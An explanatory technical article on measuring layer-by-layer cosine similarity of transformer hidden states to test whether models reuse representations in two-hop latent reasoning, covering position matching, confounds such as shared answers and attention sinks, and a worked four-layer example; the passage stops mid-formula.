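# Cosine similarity of hidden states across layers as a test of whether a model reuses representations between reasoning steps

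## Two-hop questions, hidden states and what reuse would mean

Researchers use cosine similarity between hidden states to study how a language model reaches its answers. A hidden state is the list of numbers that the network holds for one piece of its input at one stage of processing. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two such lists point in the same direction. For a question that takes two steps to answer, researchers run the model once on the whole question and once on the second step alone, then compare the hidden states of the two runs layer by layer. High similarity suggests that the model represents the intermediate result in the same form in both runs. Any further conclusion depends on what "reuse" means and on which other explanations the experimenter has excluded.

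### A two-hop question in words and in symbols

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, use the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" Answering it takes two facts: John Lennon performed the song, and Yoko Ono was his spouse. The question doesn't mention Lennon. A model that writes out its steps (a "chain of thought") can write his name first, then use it to find his spouse. A model that must answer at once has to connect the two facts within its layers, which researchers call latent or implicit reasoning.

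A question of this kind is a two-hop query, written (e1, r1, r2), where e1 is the entity that the question names (*Imagine*). Following the first relation, r1 (performer), from e1 leads to the bridge entity e2 (Lennon). Following the second relation, r2 (spouse), from e2 leads to the answer e3 (Ono). Each step is an atomic fact, also called a single-hop fact: (*Imagine*, performer) → Lennon, and (Lennon, spouse) → Ono. The notation lists the relations in the order they are followed, although the English question mentions r2 first.

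Experiments on small models use this notation as the input itself. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) made up random facts and gave every entity and relation its own token, the unit of text that a model reads. A two-hop query is an input of three tokens, e1 r1 r2, and an atomic fact is an input of two, such as e2 r2. The model has to predict the next entity in both cases. A two-hop query and the atomic fact that is its second hop form a matched pair, because both inputs end in the same relation and have the same answer. The atomic fact contains the bridge entity as a token, but the model has to work it out in the two-hop query.

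### Hidden states, the causal mask and looping

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Wang and colleagues' model had eight layers and vectors of 768 numbers. The hidden state h^l(position) is the vector at one token position after layer l. Layer 0 is the input embedding, the vector the model looks up for a token before the first layer. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the current vector at that position. This running sum is called the residual stream, and after layer 5 it equals the embedding plus five updates.

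In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. A causal mask limits attention to the current position and earlier ones, so in the input e1 r1 r2, the state at r1 can draw on e1 and r1 but not on r2. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* that the state at r1 is therefore identical whether the input is the atomic fact (e1, r1) or the two-hop query (e1, r1, r2). Comparing these two runs at r1 gives a similarity of 1 at every layer, regardless of what the model has learned. The open question concerns the second hop, where the atomic fact (e2, r2) begins with a different token.

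Information passes up through the layers once. If a model identifies Lennon at layer 5, only the layers above can look up his spouse. In an ordinary transformer, every layer has its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the model can no longer retrieve a fact stored only in the lower layers. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers more than once. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, gave the top four layers of an eight-layer model the weights of the bottom four, so layer 5 repeats layer 1 on a different input. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, compare a looped model of this design with one that has eight distinct layers. Both do the same amount of computation per token, but the looped model has 3.4 million parameters and the other has 6.6 million. The looped model can use the same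 lookup for both hops, provided that the bridge entity arrives in a form that the lower layers can process.

### Cosine similarity

For two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The value runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for a right angle to 1 for the same direction. Take u = (3, 4), which has length 5. Its cosine with (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96. With (−4, 3) it is 0. With (6, 8) it is 50/(5 × 10) = 1, although that vector is twice as long as u.

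Cosine similarity ignores vector length. For hidden states this is mostly convenient, because GPT-2-type transformers normalise a state before each layer processes it, so doubling the state hardly changes the layer's input. Length still has some effect, because the layer adds its update to the unnormalised state, and the same update changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one.

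### Facts that a model knows and cannot combine

Researchers look inside models because models often fail to combine facts that they can recall separately. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts about who is whose spouse and where the spouse comes from. The training data included two-hop questions with direct answers for 450 sets of facts, and the test used 243 other sets. The models recalled the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but they scored at chance when they could not. Training Llama 3 to hold the first-hop facts in its lower layers and the second-hop facts in higher ones did not help, so the order of storage cannot be the whole difficulty. Yet models often succeeded when one of the two facts was a real fact from pretraining, or when both invented facts had appeared in the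 same document.

Results on real-world facts are just as uneven. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tested 41 models in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* The best models combined over 80% of the fact pairs they knew when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 6% when it was a year. In an earlier study of LLaMA-2 models, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) found that the second hop was the weaker one. They saw signs of the first hop in about 70% of cases and of the second in about 60%, where chance is 50%, and only the first-hop figure grew clearly with model size. Models also have difficulty when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports results for models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on a two-hop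 question about birth years in seven short sentences. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers beat guessing, scoring about 50% where chance is 33.3%.

Training a small model from scratch lets the experimenter decide where each fact occurs. Wang and colleagues divided the atomic facts into in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) facts. The model trains on every fact as a single-hop input, but only ID facts also appear in two-hop training queries. Wang and colleagues tested chains whose hops were both ID or both OOD. Ye and colleagues added the mixed cases, which gives five sets of queries. The letters in each set's label stand for the first and second hop, in order.

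| Query set | First hop | Second hop | Number of queries | Ordinary eight-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train-II | ID | ID | 273,600 | fits them early |
| Test-II | ID | ID, in chains absent from training | 3,000 | near-perfect after long training |
| Test-OI | OOD | ID | 3,000 | improves later still |
| Test-IO | ID | OOD | 3,000 | near chance throughout |
| Test-OO | OOD | OOD | 1,987 | near chance throughout |

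The numbers and results come from Zhang and colleagues, who used a world of 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 atomic facts, 95% of them in-distribution (ID). Whether the model succeeds depends on the second hop. Ye and colleagues confirmed this by keeping chosen ID facts out of the second hop in the training queries. The model then failed on test queries that needed those facts as second hops, but did no worse on other queries.

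"OOD" means slightly different things in different studies. In the datasets of Wang, Ye and Zhang and their colleagues, ID and OOD facts involve the same entities, so a model may have seen an entity used as a bridge in training but not the fact that follows it used as a second hop. Zhang and Chen use two separate graphs of 500 entities each and draw two-hop training sentences from only one. The bridge entities in their OOD questions therefore never served as bridges in training, which makes the test harder.

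### Three meanings of "reuse"

To call a representation reused can mean any of three things, each stronger than the one before:

- (a) Shared information: both runs contain the bridge entity, in the sense that some decoder could recover it from each, possibly a different decoder for each run.
- (b) Shared format: both runs encode the entity in the same way, so that the same weights could read it from either.
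- (c) Shared computation: the model actually applies the same operation in both runs, for instance a single lookup of Lennon's spouse.

The two-dimensional vectors above show that the same information can be stored in different formats. Suppose one run encodes Lennon as (3, 4) and the other as (−4, 3), the same vector after a quarter turn. The second vector keeps all the information, since turning it back recovers the first. But a set of weights that responds to the direction (3, 4) gives 25 for the first vector and 0 for the second.

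Trained models show the same separation. Ye and colleagues could decode the bridge entity from the layer-5 state at r1 in 92.1% of cases with ID first hops while their model was still only memorising its training queries. The model could not use this information on new chains until much later.

Zhang and Chen separated information from format more directly. They built a looped model that, between its two passes, writes the bridge entity into an extra slot as a token embedding, the form in which an entity enters an atomic fact. Trained only on the answers, the model answered nearly all OOD questions correctly. They then changed only the contents of the slot, writing in the hidden state itself, rescaled to the usual length of an embedding. That state still predicted the right bridge entity for at least 99.9% of the OOD questions, yet final accuracy on them was at most 3%. Accuracy on ID questions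 stayed between 92% and 94%, so the second pass could learn to use the unfamiliar form for facts it had processed in training, but not for other facts.

Putting the bridge in the right format does not guarantee that the second hop will use it correctly either. When Zhang and Chen trained the successful version to predict every token, as language models do, its OOD accuracy peaked at 0.78 on average and ended at 0.49. The final model still answered all the atomic facts of the OOD graph, and in nearly every run it found the correct bridge for at least 86% of the OOD questions. Replacing the slot's contents with the true embedding raised accuracy by no more than 0.18. The loss occurred in the second hop, despite shared weights and a readable input, and Zhang and Chen do not know why.

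Cosine similarity relates most directly to shared format. If two states point in exactly the same direction, any weight matrix maps them to outputs that also share a direction. If the cosine is high but below 1, the outputs may still differ, because a matrix can amplify the small component in which the states differ. Two states with a low cosine may still carry the same information, as the quarter-turn example shows. Shared computation depends on what later layers do with a state, which comparing two states cannot establish. Ye and colleagues used cosine to track how states for the same entity converge during training, and they accordingly call this convergence necessary but not sufficient for generalisation.

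Even as evidence of format, a high cosine counts only if the states come from the positions and layers where the model holds the bridge entity. It must also exceed the cosine for mismatched inputs, since hidden states can share a large component whatever the input is. Both inputs in a matched pair contain r2 and lead to e3, so their states at r2 can be similar in the lowest layers because of the shared token, and in the highest because of the shared answer, regardless of the bridge entity.

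### Other ways to arrive at the right answer

A model can also answer a two-hop query correctly without reusing anything. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, write three candidate algorithms as functions. A model that has memorised every answer separately computes h(e1, r1, r2). A model that reuses one store of facts computes f(f(e1, r1), r2). A model with one store in earlier layers and another in later layers computes f2(f1(e1, r1), r2).

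The algorithms differ greatly in how much they have to store. With 1,000 people and 17 relations between them, it takes about 10 bits to specify one person. Memorising all the two-hop answers then requires 1,000 × 17 × 17 × 10 bits, or roughly 2.9 million bits. One store of atomic facts takes about 170,000 bits, and two stores take about 340,000. Johnston and colleagues trained small transformers on such questions and found that the amount of information per parameter fitted two stores better than either alternative. When the models wrote out the intermediate step, one store fitted better. The researchers do not regard the result as conclusive, and their attempts to read the bridge entity from the hidden states failed even in models whose behaviour matched the two-store account.

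The query sets help distinguish the algorithms. Memorising answers would work only on Train-II, while a single store of facts reused for both hops would work on all five sets. Two stores would work only where the later one contains the second fact, which matches the failures on Test-IO and Test-OO. Wang and colleagues reached this explanation by intervening on hidden states. In their trained model, layers up to the fifth find the bridge entity, and later layers retrieve the second fact from a copy that training creates only for facts that occur as second hops.

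The two-store account fits Test-OI less well. Johnston and colleagues' version requires that the first fact also appeared in a two-hop training query, which never happens for Test-OI. But because of the causal mask, an atomic fact and a first hop are the same input up to r1, so the lower layers can learn an OOD first hop from the atomic fact. This could explain the late success on this set.

A model can also memorise answers first and learn two-step retrieval later. Wang and colleagues' transformer exceeded 99% accuracy on its training queries after about 14,000 steps, when its accuracy on unseen ID chains had not risen above 9.2%. It took around 50 times as long to reach near-perfect accuracy on those chains. A similarity measured on Train-II queries can therefore reflect memorisation at one point in training and two-step retrieval at another, even when the model answers every query correctly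 at both.

In natural text, a model may also use a shortcut, a direct association that skips the bridge entity. When designing their test of 41 models, Yang and colleagues distinguished associations between e1 and e3 from associations between a relation and e3. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year, a model may answer "United States" because the actress and the country often appear together, or because that country is a common answer. They judged 85% of the queries in one earlier dataset to be open to shortcuts. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), reports that models form a hidden representation of the bridge entity when they reason through it and bypass that step on queries prone to shortcuts. Random symbolic facts remove most of these associations, but they don't rule out memorised answers or a second store.

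The second store is the hardest of these alternatives to detect with cosine similarity. If the upper layers have their own copy of the fact about Lennon's spouse, they might read "Lennon" in the same format as the lower layers, and the similarity would be high although the two hops share no weights. They might also use a different format, and the similarity would be low even though the model reasons in two steps. Looping forces the second pass to use the same weights, but not necessarily in the same way. Zhang and Chen's plain looped transformer never answered more than 1.2% of its OOD questions, while Zhang and colleagues, who used more two-hop training queries per atomic fact, report large gains from looping.

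## Choosing which hidden states to compare

A two-hop query (e1, r1, r2) is one token longer than the atomic fact for its second hop, (e2, r2), so a researcher has to decide which positions correspond before computing similarities. Zhang and colleagues match positions by their role in the second hop. They compare the state at r1 in the query with the state at e2 in the atomic fact (the r1–e2 comparison), and the states at r2 in both (the r2–r2 comparison).

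### The matching rule

In the atomic fact (Lennon, spouse), e2 is the token "Lennon". In the two-hop query, the model can first identify Lennon at r1, where it has seen both *Imagine* and "performer". Ye and colleagues checked that the bridge entity is encoded there by copying a state from one query into another at the same position and layer. If the copied state encodes Lennon, the second query should give the answer that follows from Lennon. This worked mainly at r1 in the middle layers, so r1 is the natural counterpart of e2. The r2 states can be compared with each other because, in both inputs, r2 is where the relation enters and where the model has to produce e3.

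An attention experiment on Zhang and colleagues' ordinary eight-layer transformer supports the same pairing. They blocked attention from r2 to the token before it, three layers at a time. Blocking it in the lower layers greatly reduced accuracy on atomic facts but hardly affected two-hop queries. Blocking it in layers 6 to 8 had little effect on atomic facts but brought two-hop accuracy close to zero. So the model collects the entity from e2 in early layers for atomic facts, and from r1 in late layers for two-hop queries. Because states that play the same role can lie at different depths, a comparison has to cover every pair of layers.

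Matching by position number would give worse pairs. It would compare e1 with e2, which are different entities, and r1 in the query with r2 in the atomic fact, though the state at r1 holds Lennon and the state at r2 is partway to producing Ono. Matching by role also extends to longer chains. In a three-hop query (e1, r1, r2, r3), the state at r2 should hold e3, so it is compared with the state at e3 in the atomic fact (e3, r3). Ye and colleagues used the layer-6 state at r2 as the representation of e3 in such queries.

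### What the causal mask fixes in advance

For the first hop, the causal mask makes the hidden state at r1 in (e1, r1, r2) identical to the state at r1 in the atomic fact (e1, r1), so their cosine similarity at the same layer is always 1. Comparing different layers across the two runs, such as layer 3 of one and layer 6 of the other, adds nothing, since it gives the same similarity as comparing those layers within a single run.

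The identity is still useful for checking code. If the cosine similarity falls below 1 by more than rounding error, the runs differ in a way they should not, for example because padding shifts the positions or dropout (randomly switching off units during training) is still active.

Ye and colleagues removed some in-distribution facts from the training data but kept the two-hop queries that start with them. The trained model could still answer queries about the removed facts, because the two-hop queries had shaped the states at r1 and other atomic facts with the same answer had made that region of the state space decodable.

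Learning about the first hop requires comparing queries that reach the same entity from different starting points. Ye and colleagues collected the layer-5 states at r1 from queries that share a bridge entity, and measured the average cosine between the states from ID facts and their mean. They then compared the states from OOD facts with the same mean. The ID score rose with accuracy on Test-II, and the OOD score rose later, with accuracy on Test-OI. This comparison tests whether the model encodes Lennon the same way whether it starts from *Imagine* or from another song. It doesn't test whether that encoding resembles the token "Lennon", which the r1–e2 comparison measures.

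The causal mask also restricts the r1–e2 comparison. The state at r1 depends only on e1 and r1, and the state at e2, the first token of its input, depends only on e2, so neither depends on r2. A Train-II query and a Test-IO query that begin with the same e1 and r1 therefore have identical r1–e2 similarities at every pair of layers, even if the model answers one query correctly and fails on the other.

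Zhang and colleagues report r1–e2 results for both Train-II and Test-IO. Both sets have ID first hops, so the two averages can differ only because the sets contain different first hops or different proportions of them. The agreement between the averages is not separate evidence that the model handles OOD second hops. Only the r2–r2 comparison can be affected by a change in the second fact.

### Shared tokens and shared answers

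In the r2–r2 comparison, however, the inputs already have several things in common before the model does any reasoning. The table lists these similarities for each comparison.

| Comparison | Tokens at the compared positions | Position in each input | Shared from the start | Similarity to expect whatever the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 in (e1, r1, r2) with r1 in (e1, r1) | same | 2 and 2 | all tokens up to r1 | exactly 1 at equal layers |
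| r1 in two inputs that reach the same e2 | usually different | 2 and 2 | the entity that follows from the first hop | high in the top layers if the model knows both facts |
| r1 in the query with e2 in the atomic fact | a relation and an entity | 2 and 1 | no tokens | some between the query's top layer and the embedding of e2 |
| r2 in the query with r2 in the atomic fact | same | 3 and 2 | the token r2 and the answer e3 | 1 at layer 0 without position encoding, and high in the top layers if both answers are correct |

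The shared token r2 still has an effect above layer 0, because the residual stream carries its embedding upwards. Zhang and colleagues tracked this with the logit lens, which decodes a hidden state as if it came from the model's final layer. In two-hop queries, the state at r2 decoded as r2 itself up to layer 5, after which e3 became more probable. A high similarity between layer 5 of the query and layer 1 of the atomic fact could therefore arise just because the state at r2 has changed little since the embedding.

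One way to reduce this effect is to compare what each layer adds to the running sum, rather than the sum itself. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) compares the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks, along with the feed-forward inputs. The block outputs do not contain the old embedding directly, although the model computes them from states that do.

The shared answer can also make the hidden states similar in the top layers. The model applies the same output weights to both final states, so if it answers both inputs correctly, both states must favour e3, whether the model found e3 through the bridge entity or memorised it. At an early checkpoint in Zhang and colleagues' training run, e3 was already probable at r2 although no clear representation of e2 had formed at r1. The model had memorised the answers, but the top-layer states of a matched pair would still both have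 favoured e3.

This confound can affect several layers. In the atomic fact, the answer has formed at r2 by about layer 5, and Zhang and colleagues could predict the final state almost perfectly from the layer-5 state with a linear map. All the atomic fact's states from layer 5 onwards may therefore resemble the query's last few states only because they all represent e3.

The same problem arises outside two-hop questions. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, compared final-token states for the same mathematics problems in 11 languages. They concluded that the languages follow a shared, English-centred path, most clearly on problems that the model solved. But the correct answer to a problem is the same number in every language, and a shared answer would also make the states more similar on solved problems. Similarity in the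 final layers therefore cannot show whether the languages share a path or only an answer.

The r1–e2 comparison is stronger evidence because it avoids most of these problems. The tokens differ, and neither state can contain the particular answer, since neither position can draw on r2. The query's top layer is still confounded, because its state is the same as in the atomic fact (e1, r1), where the model's task is to output e2. If the model uses one embedding table for both input and output, as in the decoding formula that Zhang and colleagues use, it scores e2 by the dot product between the normalised final state and the embedding of e2. Learning the first fact then moves the top-layer state towards that embedding in any model, looped or not. No layers remain after the top one to carry out a second hop, so similarity between the query's top layer and layer 0 of the atomic fact is weak evidence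 of reuse.

### The position offset

In both comparisons, the query's token stands one place later than its counterpart. How much this matters depends on how the model encodes position. GPT-2-type models learn a vector for each position and add it to the token's embedding, so the input to the first layer is E(token) + P(position). To see the effect, suppose that all these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, except that the vectors of neighbouring positions have cosine c. At layer 0 the similarities are then:

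r2–r2: (1 + c) / 2

r1–e2: c / 2

If c is 0, the r2–r2 similarity falls from 1 to 0.5, even though the token is the same. If c is 0.9, the r2–r2 similarity falls only to 0.95, but the r1–e2 similarity rises from 0 to 0.45, even though the tokens are unrelated. Position encoding can therefore hide a real match or produce a false one.

Llama-type models instead use rotary encoding, which acts only on the vectors from which a layer computes its attention scores (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*). It rotates these vectors by an angle that depends on position, so that the score between two tokens reflects the distance between them. Because nothing is added to the hidden state, a token has the same vector at layer 0 in every position. The distances also match here, because r2 comes one place after r1 in the query and one place after e2 in the atomic fact.

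Hidden states can still pick up position information through the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, while r2 can attend to three tokens in the query and two in the atomic fact. Transformers can infer position from such differences. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) describes a model that receives no position encoding. A probe trained on its hidden states did no better than chance at the input, but could detect position within four layers. By the middle layer, it predicted absolute position about as well as in a model with learned position vectors. Matching the states at layer 0 therefore does not keep position information out of later layers.

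### Why the first token is a special case

The atomic fact starts with e2, and in large language models the first token's hidden state is often unusual. The first token tends to be an attention sink, which means it receives a large share of attention whatever its meaning. Its hidden state also tends to have massive activations, which are extreme values in a few entries. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists several proposed causes of sinks, including that every later position can attend to the earliest tokens.

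*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that the length of the first token's state in Llama 2 7B jumps at the layer where the sink appears. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces massive activations to one layer and finds that their direction stays stable afterwards. Sun and colleagues followed these activations through several Llama and Qwen models. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the seventh layer introduces them and the last two cancel them. The layers between contribute values that are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the affected tokens have nearly constant states through most of the network.

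A constant component of this size makes the cosine almost useless. Suppose the state at e2 is 1000s + x, where s is a fixed direction of length 1 and x, a vector of length 10 at right angles to it, encodes Lennon. Suppose the state at r1 is x. Both states contain the same encoding, but their cosine is about 100 / (1000 × 10), or 0.01. Two first-token states with unrelated encodings would have a cosine of about 0.9999. The low value partly reflects a real difference, because normalisation shrinks x along with the rest of the e2 state, so little of it is available to later layers. In such a model, the layers before the jump are a better choice for e2.

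It is uncertain how far this applies to small symbolic models. Sun and colleagues found that sinks depend strongly on the context lengths used in training, and these models' inputs are only two or three tokens long. In Zhang and colleagues' model, r2 has to get the identity of e2 from the first position in the lower layers, so the state there can't be nearly constant. It could become nearly constant in the higher layers, where blocking attention to e2 has little effect. Plotting the average length of the state vectors at each position and layer would answer this for a given model.

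### Correcting for position

Putting a neutral token p in front of the atomic fact would remove both problems. In (p, e2, r2), e2 is in second position, like r1 in the query, and r2 is third in both runs, with three tokens to attend to. But such an input would be new to a model trained only on symbolic facts, which may process it as a malformed two-hop query, so the researcher has to check that the model still outputs e3.

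Training the model with a start marker before every input is safer. This moves e2 out of first place, although the offset of one position remains. Results in *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) suggest that a marker can take over as the sink. A fixed token placed near the beginning of the text during pre-training drew the attention that the first token would otherwise have received, but when it was more than about 16 tokens in, the first token was still the sink. These models had the fixed token throughout training, so the result doesn't show that a prefix added only at test time would work.

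Another option is to renumber the positions so that the atomic fact starts at position 2 without an extra token. With learned position vectors, this removes the offset, but the model may perform worse. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (Sinha, Kazemnejad et al., 2022) found that models with learned position vectors, across several families and sizes, did noticeably worse on sentences that started at a later position. With rotary encoding, renumbering has no effect because it leaves all distances unchanged. Renumbering doesn't give e2 an earlier token to attend to under either encoding.

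Position can also be removed after the run. For each layer and each position, the researcher averages the states over many inputs of the same kind and subtracts that average before taking the cosine:

h̃^l(position) = h^l(position) − mean of h^l(position) over inputs

In the example above, the mean at e2 is about 1000s if the encodings of different entities average out. Subtracting it leaves x and raises the cosine with the state at r1 from 0.01 to 1. Subtracting a single mean over all states removes what they all have in common. Using a separate mean for each position also removes constant differences between the two positions.

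That is a disadvantage when the question is whether the model uses a shared format. Suppose every state at r1 equals the state at the matching e2 plus the same large vector. After subtraction the two sets of states are identical, but the layers receive the uncorrected states, and weights that can process one set may fail on the other. A high similarity after subtraction shows that the model arranges entities in the same pattern at both positions. Judging whether the same weights could process both also requires the similarity of the uncorrected states.

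Zhang and colleagues use a simpler correction: they omit the position encoding at layer 0. Their layer-0 states are plain token embeddings, so the cosine of r2 with itself is exactly 1. States from layer 1 onwards include the position vectors, so a change in similarity between layers 0 and 1 may come from the position encoding instead of anything the first layer computed.

### Natural-language prompts

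In ordinary English, names often have several tokens and the relations come in a different order. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) examines hidden states at two positions in prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the last token of e1 ("Imagine") and the last token of the prompt ("is"). It uses Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a second prompt that leads the model to describe the entity the state encodes. Across six models, the bridge entity could be decoded at the last token of e1 in 41% to 78% of cases. When the model answered correctly, e3 could be decoded at the last token of the prompt in 71% to 86% of cases. For correct answers in LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity could first be decoded at layer 7.7 on average, and e3 at layer 16.9.

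The matching rule therefore still applies. With the atomic prompt "The spouse of John Lennon is", the counterpart of "Imagine" is the last token of "John Lennon", and the final tokens of the two prompts form the other pair. The last token of a name is the right one because the causal mask prevents the states at earlier tokens from depending on the full name, so the state at "John" would be the same for anyone called John.

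The English prompts lack one advantage of the symbolic task, though, because "spouse" comes before both "Imagine" and "John Lennon", so the states at both names can already contain the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues found signs of this in Llama 3 8B. On two-hop questions that the model answered correctly, the bridge entity first became decodable at the last subject token at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at layer 5.2. Patchscopes can produce common entities by chance when it decodes low layers, but strict filtering raised both averages by less than two layers and left them close together. A high similarity between the states at "Imagine" and "Lennon" could therefore come from the shared answer, Ono.

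Rewording the prompts can restore the symbolic order. In "Imagine's performer's spouse is" and "John Lennon's spouse is", the relation "spouse" comes after the bridge entity. The state at "performer" then corresponds to r1 and cannot contain the answer. The causal-mask identity also holds again, because "Imagine's performer is" and the two-hop prompt begin with the same words. In the original wording, the first-hop prompt, "The performer of Imagine is", lacks the opening "The spouse of", so its states differ from those of the two-hop prompt.

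The final tokens are no easier to interpret. Both are "is" and both lead to the same answer. That shared answer may raise their similarity well below the top layers, because it can appear early. Among 258 two-hop questions for which Liu, Liu and colleagues could decode both the bridge entity and the answer in Llama 3 8B, the answer became decodable first in 37%. They compared two-hop and single-hop prompts at both the subject and the final token, but only between equal layers, because similarities across layers were much weaker. Such a comparison would not detect a second hop that the model carries out in higher layers than the atomic fact.

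Paraphrases help separate the effect of the wording from that of the facts. MQuAKE, the question set that Liu, Liu and colleagues used, has several wordings for each question. If the atomic prompt is "John Lennon is married to", its last token differs from that of the two-hop prompt, so the template no longer guarantees any similarity at layer 0. This removes only the shared token, because the answer is still the same. Comparing two wordings of the same atomic fact also shows how similar the hidden states remain when the phrasing changes but both wordings name the entity.

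A matched pair is useful only if the model knows the atomic fact, so the choice of questions also matters. Biran and colleagues counted a case as correct when the model answered the two-hop question and its first hop, so the model may not have known the second hop on its own. Liu, Liu and colleagues required correct answers to every single-hop question, which left 609 two-hop questions for Llama 3 8B and 233 for GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters.

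## Computing and reading the layer-by-layer matrix

Once the positions are matched, the comparison needs one run of the model on the atomic fact and one on the two-hop query. In a model with L layers, each run gives L + 1 hidden states at the chosen position, counting the embedding as layer 0. The similarity matrix M holds the cosine of every state from one run with every state from the other:

```
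A = run(e2, r2)        # A[i]: state at e2 after layer i
B = run(e1, r1, r2)    # B[j]: state at r1 after layer j
for i in 0..L:
    for j in 0..L:
        M[i, j] = dot(A[i], B[j]) / (norm(A[i]) * norm(B[j]))
```

Saving the states at r2 in both runs gives the r2–r2 matrix instead. For an eight-layer model, each matrix has 81 cells computed from 18 vectors. Zhang and colleagues compute both matrices for every matched pair and average each over the pairs.

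### Rows, columns and layer numbers

Rows correspond to layers for the atomic fact, and columns to layers for the two-hop query. The cell (1, 5), which is especially high in Zhang and colleagues' looped model, compares the atomic fact after layer 1 with the query after layer 5. A high value there is consistent with the query reaching a representation after layer 5 that the atomic fact reaches after layer 1. If the axes are swapped by mistake, the query appears to be four layers ahead of the atomic fact instead of four layers behind.

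Two corners of the r1–e2 matrix help catch this mistake. M[0, L] compares the embedding of "Lennon" with the state from which the model predicts Lennon. M[L, 0] compares the top-layer state at "Lennon" with the embedding of "performer". If the model knows the first hop and uses one embedding table for input and output, M[0, L] should be higher. Plotting programs also differ on whether row 0 goes at the top or bottom, so a heat map needs labels on both axes.

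Layer numbers can be off by one. Here h^5 is the output of layer 5 and the input to layer 6, but code that counts layers from 0 may store it under "layer 4". In a looped model, this error shifts the match away from the layers that share weights.

### Which vectors to save

The usual choice is the residual stream, which Liu, Liu and colleagues write as

h^l = h^(l−1) + a^l + m^l

where a^l is the output of the attention block and m^l the output of the feed-forward block. The outputs can be compared separately, which gives an L × L matrix because no block produces the embedding. Liu, Liu and colleagues kept only the equal-layer cells, which form the main diagonal of the matrix, and suggest that similarity across layers was weak because different layers represent information in different spaces.

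States can be saved before or after layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a state's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. The division doesn't affect the cosine, but the other steps can. Suppose two layers multiply the same vector, (3, 4), by gains of (2, 1) and (1, 2). The results are (6, 4) and (3, 8), whose cosine is 0.81. A low value after normalisation can therefore come from different gains instead of different states. The argument for saving states after normalisation is that the layer's weights receive the normalised vector. States before normalisation are simpler for a first look, since one definition covers all layers.

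The same choice has to apply to every layer. Some software returns the last hidden state after the model's final normalisation and all the others before normalisation, so the normalisation alone makes the last row and column differ from the rest. Layer 0 also needs to be defined as including or excluding the position encoding.

### A worked example with four layers

Take an invented four-layer model and the r1–e2 comparison. Let p, n, f1, f2, f3 and f4 be directions of length 1, all at right angles. The embedding of "performer" points along p and the embedding of "Lennon" along n. When the model processes the token "Lennon", layers 1 to 4 add features along f1 to f4. The states are:

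| Layer | Atomic fact, at "Lennon" | Two-hop query, at "performer" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4n | 4p |
| 1 | 4n + 3f1 | 4p + 3n |
| 2 | 4n + 3f1 + 3f2 | p + 4n |
| 3 | 4n + 3f1 + 3f2 + 3f3 | p + 4n + 3f1 |
| 4 | 4n + 3f1 + 3f2 + 3f3 + 3f4 | p + 4n + 3f1 + 3f2 |

In the query, layers 1 and 2 work out that the performer is Lennon and remove most of the relation. Layers 3 and 4 then add the features that layers 1 and 2 add in the atomic fact. For M[1, 3], the dot product is 4 × 4 + 3 × 3 = 25 and the lengths are 5 and √26, so the cosine is 0.98. The full matrix is:

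| | Query 0 | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic 0 | 0 | 0.60 | **0.97** | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Atomic 1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.78 | **0.98** | 0.85 |
| Atomic 2 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.84 | **0.99** |
| Atomic 3 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Atomic 4 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The bold cells form a diagonal two places to the right of the main one, matching the two-layer delay built into the example. They are also the only cells that are the highest in both their row and their column. Checking rows alone would be misleading in the last column, where the rows for atomic layers 3 and 4 reach 0.88 and 0.80 even though the query ends before reaching any counterpart to those layers.

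Ten of the 25 cells exceed 0.7, but only three of them compare states that match by design. The other seven are high because they are near one of those three in the matrix.

### Why one match spreads to its neighbours

Each layer adds an update u to the vector it receives, so consecutive states have most of their content in common. If u is at right angles to both the query's current state and the atomic state, then

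M[i, j+1] = M[i, j] / √(1 + ρ²), where ρ = ‖u‖ / ‖h^j‖

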